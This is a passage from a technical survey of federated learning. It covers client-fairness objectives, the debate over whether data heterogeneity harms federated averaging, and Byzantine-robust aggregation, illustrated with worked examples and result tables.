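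A rule against raising any client's loss can also stop training early. In the five-hospital example, every value between 0.9 and 3.0 is Pareto stationary, because moving in either direction raises at least one hospital's loss. If training starts at zero with $\varepsilon=1$ and takes small steps, it stops at a shared value of about 0.9, leaving the fifth hospital with a loss of 4.41. The survey *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025) names this lack of control over which solution is found as the main disadvantage of methods that seek a single solution.

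Wang and colleagues compared all these methods on the three kinds of clothing, with one client for each kind. They label the last column "variance", but its values match the standard deviation.

| Method | Shirts | Pullovers | T-shirts | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 64.3% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% | 11.5 |
| AFL | 76.6% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 78.1% | 1.1 |
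| q-FFL, $q=5$ | 71.3% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 78.5% | 5.2 |
| q-FFL, $q=15$ | 77.1% | 75.4% | 60.7% | 71.1% | 7.5 |
| FedMGDA+, $\varepsilon=1$ | 72.5% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 6.4 |
| FedFV, $\alpha=0$ | 61.1% | 89.3% | 91.1% | 80.5% | 13.8 |
| FedFV, $\alpha=2/3$ | 77.9% | 81.5% | 81.5% | 80.3% | 1.8 |

FedFV with $\alpha=2/3$ gave the best accuracy on shirts and lost almost no average accuracy. But with $\alpha=0$, when the server removed every conflict it found, accuracy on shirts was lower than under FedAvg. The gain on this task therefore seems to come from letting high-loss clients keep their gradients, which is close to what q-FFL does. Too much emphasis on the worst client can reduce accuracy for others; with $q=15$, accuracy on T-shirts fell by 29 points.

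Wang and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 images among 100 clients, each holding about two classes. FedAvg averaged 46.9% accuracy across clients and 19.8% on the worst 5% of them. FedFV reached 50.4% and 32.2% when it also used stored gradients from the previous ten rounds. q-FFL with $q=5$ raised accuracy on the worst 5% to 26.6% but lowered the overall average to 45.3%.

### Noisy data and loss gaps

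A client may have a high loss because its scans are blurred, its data was labelled carelessly or its task is harder, rather than because training gave it too little weight. No model could do well on such data, but AFL and q-FFL would still give the client more weight.

Mohri and colleagues argue for AFL with an example that illustrates the problem. Two clients see the same input. The label is always 1 at client A, while at client B it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model assigns probability $p$ to label 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true label. B's lowest possible average loss is 0.69, at $p=0.5$.

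| Objective | $p$ | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary average | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| AFL | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Equal loss gaps | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

AFL lowers the highest loss, as intended, but does so with a model that predicts A's labels no better than chance, although they are perfectly predictable. Its predictions for B are still right only half the time.

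In *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026) propose comparing clients by their loss gaps, $r_i(w)=F_i(w)-F_i^*$, where $F_i^*$ is the lowest loss that a model trained on client $i$'s data alone could reach. A model is fair in this sense if the gaps are similar across clients. In the example, A's lowest loss is 0, and the gaps are equal at $p=0.8$. The ordinary average gives a value between this one and AFL's.

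Their algorithm, EAGLE, adds the variance of the gaps to the average loss. A setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty, and the gradient of client $i$ gets the weight

$$1+\frac{4\lambda}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(r_i(w)-r_j(w)\bigr).$$

In the earlier example, A and B have losses of 0.2 and 0.8. If their lowest attainable losses are 0.05 and 0.75, the gaps are 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B. With $\lambda=1$, EAGLE gives A a weight of 1.4 and B a weight of 0.6, whereas q-FFL with $q=1$ gives B four times the weight of A. Above $\lambda=2.5$, B's weight is negative, so training raises B's loss to make the gaps equal.

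This danger also appears in one of the experiments, where five clients held handwritten digits with different shares of ambiguous images. Under FedAvg, every client did better than it could alone, and the worst gap was −0.083. With $\lambda=0.3$, EAGLE improved the worst gap to −0.099 and raised accuracy from 88.9% to 89.7%. With $\lambda=3$, the variance of the gaps fell from 0.081 to 0.005, but the worst gap rose to 0.322, accuracy fell to 81.8%, and every client did worse than with its own model.

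On a heavily skewed split of handwritten characters, EAGLE with $\lambda=1$ reduced the worst gap from 0.106 under FedAvg to 0.073. The results varied by more than 0.1 between runs, so this is weak evidence of a gain for the worst client.

EAGLE requires $F_i^*$, which Erraji and colleagues estimate by training a model for each client and testing it on held-out data. This works only if the client has enough examples. A small clinic that trains a poor model will have a high estimate and therefore a small gap, so it gets less weight even if the shared model performs badly on its data. EAGLE also requires all clients to stay available, which rules out most federations of phones.

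Still, comparing a group's performance with what is attainable for that group helps interpret older results. On the census records, accuracy was 12.6 points lower for people with a doctorate than for everyone else. A model trained only on doctorate holders reached 73.6% for them, four points above the pooled model. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from a harder prediction task or from having only 413 examples, and the pooled model accounts for the remaining four points.

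### Domain skew in the 2023 benchmark

The benchmark by Huang and colleagues, in which each client holds a different domain, is a harder test for AFL. The survey's standard deviation column appears to hold roughly the variance divided by 100, so the table uses standard deviations calculated from the accuracies. FedProto, whose clients share an average feature vector for each class, was not designed for fairness.

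| Dataset | Method | Average | Worst domain | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | FedAvg | 58.1% | 34.7% | 20.7 |
| Digits | SCAFFOLD | 77.4% | 26.6% | 29.4 |
| Digits | AFL | 76.9% | 32.9% | 25.6 |
| Digits | FedProto | 68.2% | 34.6% | 23.4 |
| PACS | FedAvg | 78.3% | 64.2% | 9.4 |
| PACS | SCAFFOLD | 55.3% | 45.4% | 6.2 |
| PACS | AFL | 82.2% | 72.9% | 5.6 |
| PACS | FedProto | 83.5% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
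| Office-Caltech | FedAvg | 75.6% | 67.9% | 5.5 |
| Office-Caltech | SCAFFOLD | 57.8% | 39.8% | 16.8 |
| Office-Caltech | AFL | 77.1% | 68.9% | 6.2 |
| Office-Caltech | FedProto | 83.3% | 76.0% | 5.8 |

In the Digits results, a good average hides poor accuracy for one client. SCAFFOLD raised average accuracy by 19 points over FedAvg, mostly through gains on the USPS numerals and a set of synthetic digits, but accuracy on SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, fell from 34.7% to 26.6%. A developer who looked only at the average would choose SCAFFOLD, even though FedAvg works better for the SVHN client.

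AFL did not protect that client either. Its accuracy on SVHN was 32.9%, about two points below FedAvg's, although AFL is designed to help the worst-performing client. AFL acts on training losses, and a lower training loss need not mean higher test accuracy. Its weights may also have changed too slowly to matter within 50 rounds. With only one random seed, the two-point difference could equally be due to chance.

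On PACS, AFL raised average accuracy and reduced the spread across domains, with accuracy on art paintings, the worst domain, rising by almost nine points. SCAFFOLD also had a smaller spread than FedAvg, but only because it was less accurate on all four domains, with the largest drops where FedAvg was strong.

FedProto beat AFL on the worst domain in each of the three datasets, so better features may help a poorly served client more than reweighting the same losses. FedHEAL, one of the newer methods that Mukhtiar and colleagues describe, works on both features and weighting. The server discards unimportant parameter updates so that they do not outweigh those of poorly served clients, and it combines the rest to keep the model from favouring some domains.

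### Groups that cut across clients

None of these objectives protects a group whose members are spread across all clients. In the example of the two hospitals with equal accuracy, AFL and q-FFL might do little to help such a group, because the losses they compare could be the same.

Group bias can also spread from one client to the rest. Suppose five banks jointly train a credit model in which one parameter sets the weight given to an applicant's sex. The best value is 0 on the records of four banks and 1 on those of the fifth. Averaging gives 0.2, so all five banks use a model that takes sex into account, although four of them would not have learned such a model alone.

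Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, found this effect in real datasets that were naturally divided between clients. A few biased clients unintentionally stored their bias in a small number of parameters, and the shared model came to depend more on the sensitive attribute as training went on. The resulting bias was higher than in a model trained on the pooled data, so federated training itself must have added to it.

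Having each client check that the model treats groups equally on its own data does not guarantee equal treatment overall. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe how Hamman and Dutta (2024) separate three sources of unfairness, called unique, redundant and masked disparity. The table illustrates them with two banks' loan approval rates for men and women. In the redundant case, 90% of the men apply to bank A and 90% of the women to bank B. In the other two cases, half the men and half the women apply to each bank.

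| Disparity | Bank A, men and women | Bank B, men and women | Overall, men and women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| Redundant | 50%, 50% | 10%, 10% | 46%, 14% |
| Masked | 60%, 40% | 40%, 60% | 50%, 50% |

With masked disparity, an audit of the whole federation shows no disparity even though both banks treat men and women differently. With redundant disparity, both banks pass their own audits, but men are over three times as likely as women to get a loan overall. Local and global fairness conflict in this second case. To close the overall gap, the model must either approve the same share of applicants at both banks, even if those at bank A are better able to repay, or favour women over men at one of the banks. Hamman and Dutta formulate an optimisation problem whose solution gives the highest possible accuracy for chosen limits on local and global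 unfairness.

FairFed aims for global group fairness by changing the averaging weights. Clients reduce bias in their own training. In each round, they measure the shared model's gap between groups on their own data, using the statistical parity or equal opportunity difference. The server then gives more weight in the next average to clients whose gap is close to the global gap.

Suppose the global gap is 10 points and three equally weighted clients report gaps of 8, 12 and 40 points, which gives mismatches of 2, 2 and 30 points. If the server subtracts from each client's weight the difference between its mismatch and the average mismatch, the weights become 0.43, 0.43 and 0.15. This limits the influence of a client with strongly biased data. But the rule favours clients whose gaps are close to the global gap, even when the global gap is large. If the global gap were 30 points, a client with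 no gap would have a mismatch of 30 points and would lose weight, even though the model treats its patients or customers equally.

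## Does heterogeneity harm plain averaging in practice?

Most of the methods described so far are alternatives to FedAvg, and they are usually justified by the claim that plain averaging works badly when clients' data differ. Researchers disagree about how far this is true of real clients' data.

Solid theory supports the view that heterogeneity harms plain averaging. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that gradient dissimilarity can make FedAvg converge much more slowly than gradient descent on the joint loss. The standard upper bounds on FedAvg's error match such constructed worst cases, so tightening them requires further assumptions.

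In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022), Wang, Das and colleagues accept these bounds but argue that they describe a worst case rarely seen in natural data. They point out that SCAFFOLD needs far fewer rounds than FedAvg in theory and on artificially heterogeneous data, but the two perform about equally well on many realistic federated datasets.

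### Cancellation between clients

Their argument starts with a step in the usual proof. Suppose client $i$ takes $K$ local steps of size $\eta$ from the shared model $w$ and ends at $w_i^{(K)}$. The average of the gradients it followed on the way is

$$P_i(w)=\frac{w-w_i^{(K)}}{\eta K}.$$

The bias $B_i(w)=\nabla F_i(w)-P_i(w)$ is the difference between the client's gradient at the shared model and this average. Since the server averages the clients' changes, only the average bias affects the shared model. The usual proof replaces it with something larger:

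$$\Bigl\lVert\frac{1}{M}\sum_i B_i(w)\Bigr\rVert^2\le\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\lVert B_i(w)\rVert^2 .$$

This inequality does not account for cancellation between clients' biases. If one client has a bias of 5 and another a bias of −5, the left-hand side is 0 and the right-hand side is 25. The proof then bounds the right-hand side by a term that grows with gradient dissimilarity and with the square of $K$, although the true bias may level off as local training converges.

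Wang and colleagues propose measuring the average directly, at the optimum $w^*$ of the joint loss:

$$\rho=\Bigl\lVert\frac{1}{M}\sum_i P_i(w^*)\Bigr\rVert .$$

They call $\rho$ the average drift at optimum. The model should not move at $w^*$, so any average movement there is an error. At other points, even clients with identical data have a bias, because their gradients shrink as local training progresses.

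The earlier two-client example shows the difference between the two measures. Its losses have curvatures 1 and 9, and the step size is 0.1. The table also includes a version in which both losses have curvature 1.

| Curvatures | Local steps | Biases at the optimum | $\rho^2$ | Average squared bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 9 | 2 | 0.045, −0.405 | 0.032 | 0.083 |
| 1 and 9 | 10 | 0.314, −0.800 | 0.059 | 0.369 |
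| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.025, −0.025 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 and 1 | 10 | 0.174, −0.174 | 0 | 0.030 |

With equal curvature, the biases cancel and FedAvg has no error to correct. For quadratic losses the reason is general. If $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of client $i$'s loss, its bias at the optimum is

$$B_i(w^*)=Q_i\nabla F_i(w^*),\qquad Q_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{h=0}^{K-1}\bigl[I-(I-\eta H_i)^h\bigr].$$

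The matrix $Q_i$ gives the share of the client's gradient that local training removes, averaged over the steps. When all clients have the same curvature, they have the same $Q_i$, and their biases sum to zero because their gradients sum to zero at $w^*$. The clients' optima can still be any distance apart, so gradient dissimilarity can be arbitrarily large.

### Linear regression with a shared labelling rule

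Equal curvature is a strong condition, but cancellation can also occur without it. Wang and colleagues consider linear regression in which every client's labels follow the same rule,

$$y=\langle w^*,x\rangle+\varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and does not depend on the input $x$. The clients therefore share $P(y\mid x)$, but their inputs can come from very different distributions. At $w^*$, client $i$'s gradient is, up to sign, the average of $\varepsilon x$ over its examples. This average is rarely zero with finite data, and noisier labels make it larger, so gradient dissimilarity has no upper limit.

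The gradients come from random noise, however, so clients with high curvature are as likely to pull in one direction as in the opposite one. As the number of clients grows, their biases average out. The distance to the optimum after $T$ rounds then follows

$$w^{(T)}-w^*=\Bigl[\frac{1}{M}\sum_i(I-\eta A_i)^K\Bigr]^T\bigl(w^{(0)}-w^*\bigr),$$

where $A_i$ is the average of $xx^\top$ at client $i$. With a small enough step size, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, and more local steps make it shrink faster. Suppose that there is one parameter, half the clients have curvature 1 and the other half curvature 9, and the step size is again 0.1. One local step per round halves the distance, and ten reduce it by 83%. The same curvatures displaced the model in the two-client example because there the steeper loss always pulled towards 1.

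Cancellation depends on having many clients. With $n$ examples at each of $M$ clients, the drift is of order $1/\sqrt{nM}$, while a client's gradient at the optimum is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, averaging therefore reduces the effect by a factor of $\sqrt M$, which is about 100 for 10,000 phones but only 2 for four hospitals.

The model must also be able to represent the shared rule. Suppose the true rule is $y=x^2$, the model is $y=wx$, one client sees only $x=1$ and the other sees only $x=3$. The best $w$ is 1 for the first client and 3 for the second, and the second client's loss has nine times the curvature of the first's. This is the two-client example on a different scale. FedAvg with ten local steps settles at about 2.2, while the joint optimum is 2.8, even though both clients use the same labelling rule.

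For strongly convex losses in general, Wang and colleagues prove that the effect of data heterogeneity enters their bound only through $\rho$. If clients use exact gradients and all take part, the squared distance to the optimum after $T$ rounds is of order

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{T\min\{\kappa,K\}}{16\kappa}\Bigr)+\rho^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. With $\rho=0$, $\kappa=100$ and $K=10$, FedAvg needs roughly a tenth as many rounds as gradient descent, again ignoring constants. If $\rho$ is not zero, the second term remains however long training lasts, and its hidden constant grows as the smallest curvature approaches zero.

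Even when $\rho$ is small, the model can move away from the joint optimum if the server selects only a few clients per round. In the equal-curvature example, $\rho$ is zero, but if the server picks one client at random and that client takes ten steps, the model moves from the joint optimum of 0.5 to either 0.17 or 0.83. A small $\rho$ also does not mean that the joint optimum suits every client, since 0.5 is equally far from both clients' best values.

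### Drift on natural federated datasets

Wang and colleagues measured the drift on two datasets with natural clients: FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters divided by writer, and Stack Overflow posts used for next-word prediction. They trained a model with ordinary mini-batch gradient descent to approximate $w^*$, then trained the clients from it for increasing numbers of local steps. On both datasets, $\rho^2$ stayed close to zero while the average squared bias slowly grew.

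They also checked several points in a FedAvg run on FEMNIST. At rounds 50 and 100, the average squared bias was about ten times the squared norm of the average bias. Both quantities levelled off as the number of local steps grew, whereas the standard bound grows with the square of that number.

These measurements support the claim that the usual proof overstates drift on natural data. They don't extend the convergence theorem to neural networks, whose losses are not strongly convex and have no single optimum at which to measure $\rho$. The two datasets also come from cross-device settings with many clients, where cancellation should work best.

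### The 2023 benchmark under label skew

Huang and colleagues' label-skew results show how much other methods gain over FedAvg on artificial splits. The table compares FedAvg with the best of nine other methods at each value of the Dirichlet parameter $\beta$, where a smaller $\beta$ means heavier skew.

| Dataset | $\beta$ | FedAvg | Best alternative | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
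| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 70.6% | FedProx, 71.2% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 67.0% | SCAFFOLD, 68.3% | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 63.9% | SCAFFOLD, 68.3% | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 60.4% | FedNova, 64.1% | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 68.5% | FedProx, 72.4% | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 69.7% | SCAFFOLD, 72.8% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 69.2% | FedDyn, 70.3% | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 68.9% | SCAFFOLD, 68.2% | −0.7 |

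On CIFAR-10, FedAvg loses ten points of accuracy between the mildest and the heaviest skew, and the best alternative recovers less than four of them. On CIFAR-100, FedAvg's accuracy hardly changes with skew, and the alternatives' lead over it shrinks as skew grows, whereas the drift account predicts that the lead would widen.

No method wins consistently, so a developer could not have chosen the right one in advance. FedNova was the best method on CIFAR-10 at $\beta=0.1$, but on CIFAR-100 at the same $\beta$ it reached 27.9%, against 68.9% for FedAvg. SCAFFOLD beat FedAvg by three points on CIFAR-100 at $\beta=0.5$, but it was twelve points behind in the tests of MOON, which used the same type of network, number of clients and $\beta$. Differences in tuning probably matter more here than differences between the algorithms.

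Picking the best of nine alternatives after seeing the results also favours the alternatives. If all ten methods were equally good and each score had an independent random error of half a point, the best of the nine would still beat FedAvg by about 0.7 points on average. The 0.6-point lead at $\beta=1.0$ on CIFAR-10 is therefore no evidence of an improvement. The four-point leads are harder to explain by chance, but the benchmark used a single random seed.

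Some entries are also implausible. On MNIST, FedNova's accuracy is 99.88% at $\beta=0.1$, higher than at any milder skew, while every other method does worse at $\beta=0.1$ than at $\beta=1.0$. FedNTD, a distillation method, scores 31.4% on MNIST at $\beta=0.5$ but 78.9% at the stronger skew of $\beta=0.3$. The odd rise in FedAvg's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST mentioned earlier may come from two swapped figures. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a completely fair comparison is difficult because the methods come from different code bases.

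The benchmark does not directly test the regression argument, because label skew makes $P(y\mid x)$ differ between clients, as in the earlier cancer centre example. This difference is small for clear photographs, where the image alone almost determines the label, and larger for ambiguous ones.

### Choosing a method automatically

If the best method depends on the data, a federation could try to choose a method for each case. Pang and colleagues, some of whom work at the federated-learning company OctaiPipe, automated this choice in two ways. In the first, software tests the clients for label skew, feature skew and outliers, and a language model uses the results to pick an aggregation method. In the second, a genetic search tries eight configurations and keeps the best. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs. The bearings task is to detect faulty machine bearings from vibration readings.

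| Data | FedAvg | Language model's choice | Genetic search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bearings, evenly spread | 72.5% | 72.1% | – |
| Bearings, label skew | 61.9% | 63.6% | 66.8% |
| Bearings, feature skew | 68.1% | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-10, $\beta=0.3$ | 35.1% | 37.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, $\beta=0.1$ | 21.2% | 26.0% | – |

The pattern agrees with the 2023 benchmark. FedAvg loses more than ten points under label skew on the bearings data, and the search recovers about half of that loss. The gain on CIFAR-10 at $\beta=0.1$ is much larger than the variation between runs, but the gains under feature skew are not.

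The CIFAR-10 models were weak, however, with accuracies of 21% to 37%, where guessing gives 10%. With 50 or 100 clients, FedAvg did not learn at all, even at the mildest skew tested ($\beta=0.5$). The fixed training settings probably caused this failure, since FedAvg reached 47% in the FedFV experiments with 100 clients holding about two classes each. A search that happened to find a method suited to those settings would therefore appear more effective than it is.

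### What artificial splits distort

Much of the evidence for severe harm comes from splits that give each client one or two classes. Nguyen and colleagues collect published results for CIFAR-100, including one series that uses a ResNet-50 and 40 of 200 clients per round. Accuracy was 66.3% for $\beta$ between about 0.3 and 1, and 61.2% for $\beta$ between about 0.1 and 0.3. It fell to 34.4% when each client had three to five of the hundred classes, and to 18.5% with one or two. Few real clients have images of only two kinds of object, so the steepest part of this decline may have little practical relevance.

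Dirichlet splits can instead make training look easier than it is. In their review, Nguyen and colleagues argue that training on splits with a fixed $\beta$ often converges faster and more smoothly than in real deployments, because these splits mainly vary label proportions. The splits leave out the long tail of very small clients, devices that come and go, and inputs whose appearance changes together with their labels. To imitate these conditions, Nguyen and colleagues recommend varying $\beta$, using realistic client sizes and letting only some clients take part in each round.

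Natural partitions preserve these features. Nguyen and colleagues describe FLamby as a collection of healthcare datasets that keeps each site's data together, on the grounds that shuffled labels cannot reproduce the differences between hospitals. FedScale assigns data to their real owners and adds records of when devices were available. Another approach learns the mixture of label distributions in a live federation, then samples artificial clients from that mixture.

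According to the review, training is generally slower and less stable on natural partitions than on evenly mixed data. The review compares FEMNIST with EMNIST, the similarly sized dataset from which FEMNIST derives. The median published accuracy is 80.9% on FEMNIST and 88.8% on EMNIST, and training on FEMNIST takes about 400 to 1,000 rounds to stabilise.

Despite appearances, this is compatible with the near-zero drift that Wang and colleagues measured on FEMNIST, because small clients and partial participation can slow training even if the average drift is zero. Part of the eight-point gap also does not come from how the data are divided, since the medians are from papers with different networks and methods, and some versions of EMNIST have as few as 26 classes, compared with 62 for FEMNIST.

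The earlier results on natural sites were also mixed. FedAvg at least matched pooled training on the tissue slides but fell well short of it on the wildlife photographs.

### Unequal amounts of data

Differences in the amount of data at each site can even help. Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging*, trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from a single research collection. They divided 800 scans among eight sites, either 100 at each or 450 at one and 50 at each of the others. Over ten runs, the unequal split reached an AUC of about 90 and the equal split about 86. AUC is the probability, here in per cent, that the model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random healthy person. The gap between the two splits narrowed as the total number of scans grew.

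Kurian and colleagues suggest that the large site trains a better model, which the small sites then build on. Another possible, related explanation is that the large site dominates the average. If all sites make the same number of passes over their data, the large site takes nine times as many steps as each small one and also has nine times the averaging weight. By the earlier calculation for FedNova, this gives it about 92% of the influence on the shared model, so training is close to ordinary training at one site.

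The experiment kept the balance of diagnoses the same at every site and mixed scans from one source. It therefore did not test the effect of label skew, or of a large hospital whose patients differ from those at other hospitals.

### A shared rule with separate inputs

The clearest recent failure of FedAvg is on a physics problem. In *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange*, Tang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict how temperature along a rod changes under a given heat source. All ten clients had the same labelling rule because they shared the same physical law, but each client's heat sources had a different shape, with no overlap between clients. Client 0 had the smoothest sources, which change the temperature most.

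| Client | Error if nothing changed | FedAvg, separate inputs | FedAvg, shuffled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.448 | 0.432 | 0.070 |
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.119 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.070 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.069–0.070 | 0.070–0.071 | 0.069–0.070 |

The first column gives the errors of a forecast that the temperature stays at its starting profile. For clients 2 to 9 this forecast is almost as good as any, since their heat sources have little effect. FedAvg learned little more than this forecast, so it predicted poorly for client 0. When the researchers shuffled the same data among the clients, FedAvg worked for all of them, so the failure cannot have been due to the network being too small for the task.

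A linear model would behave differently. If each of ten clients had data about its own separate parameter, the other nine would not change it, and each round could remove up to a tenth of the parameter's remaining error. After the 30 rounds used in this experiment, as little as about 4% of the error could be left. In a neural network, all clients share the same weights, so training on one kind of input can undo what another client has learned, which the regression argument does not account for.

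The failure was broader on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. With five clients holding separate inputs, FedAvg's mean squared errors were 35 to 164 times those of a network trained on the pooled data. Tang and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having clients exchange inputs and locally trained models, then use the models to label one another's inputs.

These are extreme conditions, since real clients' inputs usually overlap. In the heat equation experiments, clients also made 50 passes over their data between averages, and the results do not show whether fewer passes would have avoided the failure.

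### Pretrained starting points

The benchmark networks are mostly small and trained for one task, whereas many federations now fine-tune large pretrained models. In a convex problem, a better starting point does not change where FedAvg converges. The two-client example drifts to 0.61 with ten local steps even if it starts at the optimum of 0.9. A large pretrained network may avoid this drift because it can fit nearly all clients' examples at once. Each client's gradient would then be close to zero at the joint optimum, leaving little drift to correct.

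Experiments suggest that starting from trained weights reduces the harm from heterogeneity but doesn't remove it. When Zhao and colleagues gave each client data from only one class, FedAvg did far better starting from an already trained network than from scratch, but still fell well short of training on pooled data. In results compiled by Nguyen and colleagues for CIFAR-100 under strong skew, a large vision transformer reached 75% to 77% accuracy, while the convolutional networks reached at most 61%. They credit the architecture, but such transformers usually start from pretrained weights, which may explain much of the gap.

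In the LEAN experiments, by contrast, methods that average low-rank adapters for pretrained models failed under heavy skew, although the error from averaging the factors separately may have contributed. Kurian and colleagues plan to test whether pretraining on a related task, such as predicting sex from a brain scan, lets a federation use sites with even fewer scans.

### An experiment that could settle the question

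A direct test would train the same model twice on a natural federation, once with each client's own data and once after shuffling all examples among the clients. Each client would have the same number of examples and the same availability record in both runs. Any difference in accuracy would then come from how the examples are distributed among clients, an effect that comparing FEMNIST with EMNIST cannot isolate.

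Varying the number of local steps would show how much of that difference comes from drift. FedAvg has no drift when every client takes part and takes one step on all its local data. A difference that appears only with longer local training would support corrections such as SCAFFOLD. If the difference is just as large with one step, something else causes it and correcting drift cannot remove it.

The test would need several random seeds, a step size tuned separately for each method, and runs of the same network from both random and pretrained weights. It should also report accuracy for each client, because an average over ten clients could hide a failure like client 0's. Running it on a few hospitals as well as on thousands of phones would show whether cancellation between clients is as weak in small federations as the theory implies.

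## Can an unusual honest client be told from an attacker?

Suppose six hospitals send the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 and −1.0, and the server is told that one of the six is Byzantine. If the attacker sent −1.0, the honest mean is 1.4. If the attacker sent 3.0, the honest mean is 0.6. The server receives the same six numbers in both cases, so any value it chooses is at least 0.4 away from the honest mean in one of them.

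The median, 1.0, is off by 0.4 either way, so no rule can guarantee a smaller error here. Knowing how much honest hospitals normally differ would not help, because the honest updates have a variance of 0.644 in both cases. More rounds would not help either if the attacker keeps behaving like a hospital with unusual patients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that the server should ignore such an update if it comes from an attacker but learn from it if it comes from a client with rare data, and that the server cannot tell which it is.

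### The breakdown point under heterogeneity

In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues turn this argument into limits that hold for every algorithm. They describe the honest clients by $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity, which requires that for every model $w$

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2\le G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla F_H(w)\rVert^2 .$$

This is SCAFFOLD's condition, restricted to honest clients and rearranged, which makes $B^2$ smaller by one. At the optimum, the bound is still just $G^2$.

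Even simple problems can need the second term. Suppose two clients fit $y=wx$, one with the single record $x=1$, $y=0$ and the other with $x=0$, $y=1$. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, so the left-hand side is $w^2/4$, which no constant can bound for all $w$. But $w^2/4$ is also the squared mean gradient, so the condition holds with $G=0$ and $B=1$.

With $f$ Byzantine clients among $n$, the breakdown point is $1/(2+B^2)$. If $f/n$ reaches it, no algorithm can guarantee any bound on the error. Below it, every algorithm can end up with an honest loss that exceeds the minimum by at least

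$$\frac{f\,G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(n-(2+B^2)f\bigr)},$$

where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature of the honest clients' joint loss. The table gives this bound for ten clients, in units of $G^2/(8\mu)$.

| Byzantine clients | $B=0$ | $B=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | Unlimited |

For $B=1$, increasing the number of attackers from two to three makes the bound six times larger, and with four, the fraction of attackers exceeds the breakdown point of one third. The older limit of one half applies only if $B=0$.

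The proof is a larger version of the six-hospital example, with three groups of clients:

- $f$ clients have the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w-z\rVert^2$, which is lowest at $z$.
- $f$ clients have the loss $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is lowest at 0.
- The other $n-2f$ clients have the loss $\frac{1}{2K}\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is almost flat if $K$ is large.

Either of the two steep groups could be the Byzantine one. The honest optimum is 0 if the Byzantine group is the one at $z$, and lies between 0 and $z$ if it is the steep group at 0. The honest loss has the same curvature $c$ in both scenarios, so if the two optima are a distance $d$ apart, the model with the smallest worst-case error lies halfway between them and has an error of $cd^2/8$ in each scenario.

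As the remaining clients' losses become flatter, the steep honest group has more influence on where the optimum lies. Flatness also makes the honest gradients less alike, and $B$ limits how much they can differ. As $K$ grows, the ratio of the gradients' variance to their squared mean approaches $(n-2f)/f$. If $B^2\ge(n-2f)/f$, or equivalently $f/n\ge 1/(2+B^2)$, then $K$ can grow without limit. The proof moves $z$ further away as $K$ grows, which increases the error.

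Suppose six honest hospitals and four attackers posing as hospitals train a model together, and one parameter matters only for a rare disease. Four of the honest hospitals see the disease and need the parameter to be 0, while the attackers pretend to need a different value. The other two honest hospitals never see the disease, so any value works for them. This leaves a four-to-four tie, even though six of the ten participants are honest.

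In an experiment with logistic regression on MNIST, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest clients a single digit class and added between one and nine attackers that reversed their updates. All four robust rules they tested failed once attackers made up more than a quarter of the clients. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$, but the experiment covered only these four rules, and another might have tolerated more attackers. The theorem's bound is also for the worst case, so a particular federation can do better.

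The lower bound cannot be raised much. With an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule and $\kappa B^2<1$, gradient descent reaches an error of at most $\kappa G^2/(2\mu(1-\kappa B^2))$ in the long run. Substituting the smallest possible $\kappa$, which is $f/(n-2f)$, gives an upper bound four times the lower bound, with the same breakdown point. Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that attains this $\kappa$ exactly, though some come within a constant factor of it.

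### Bucketing

Robust rules can also fail without an attacker. If 51 honest clients send 1 and 50 send −1, the mean is about 0.01, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return 1. Each rule is designed to find a representative client, but no client in this federation is representative.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi propose bucketing, a step before the robust rule. It shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, and passes each bucket's average to the rule. With $s=2$, about half of the buckets in this example contain a 1 and a −1, which average to zero, so the median is almost always zero.

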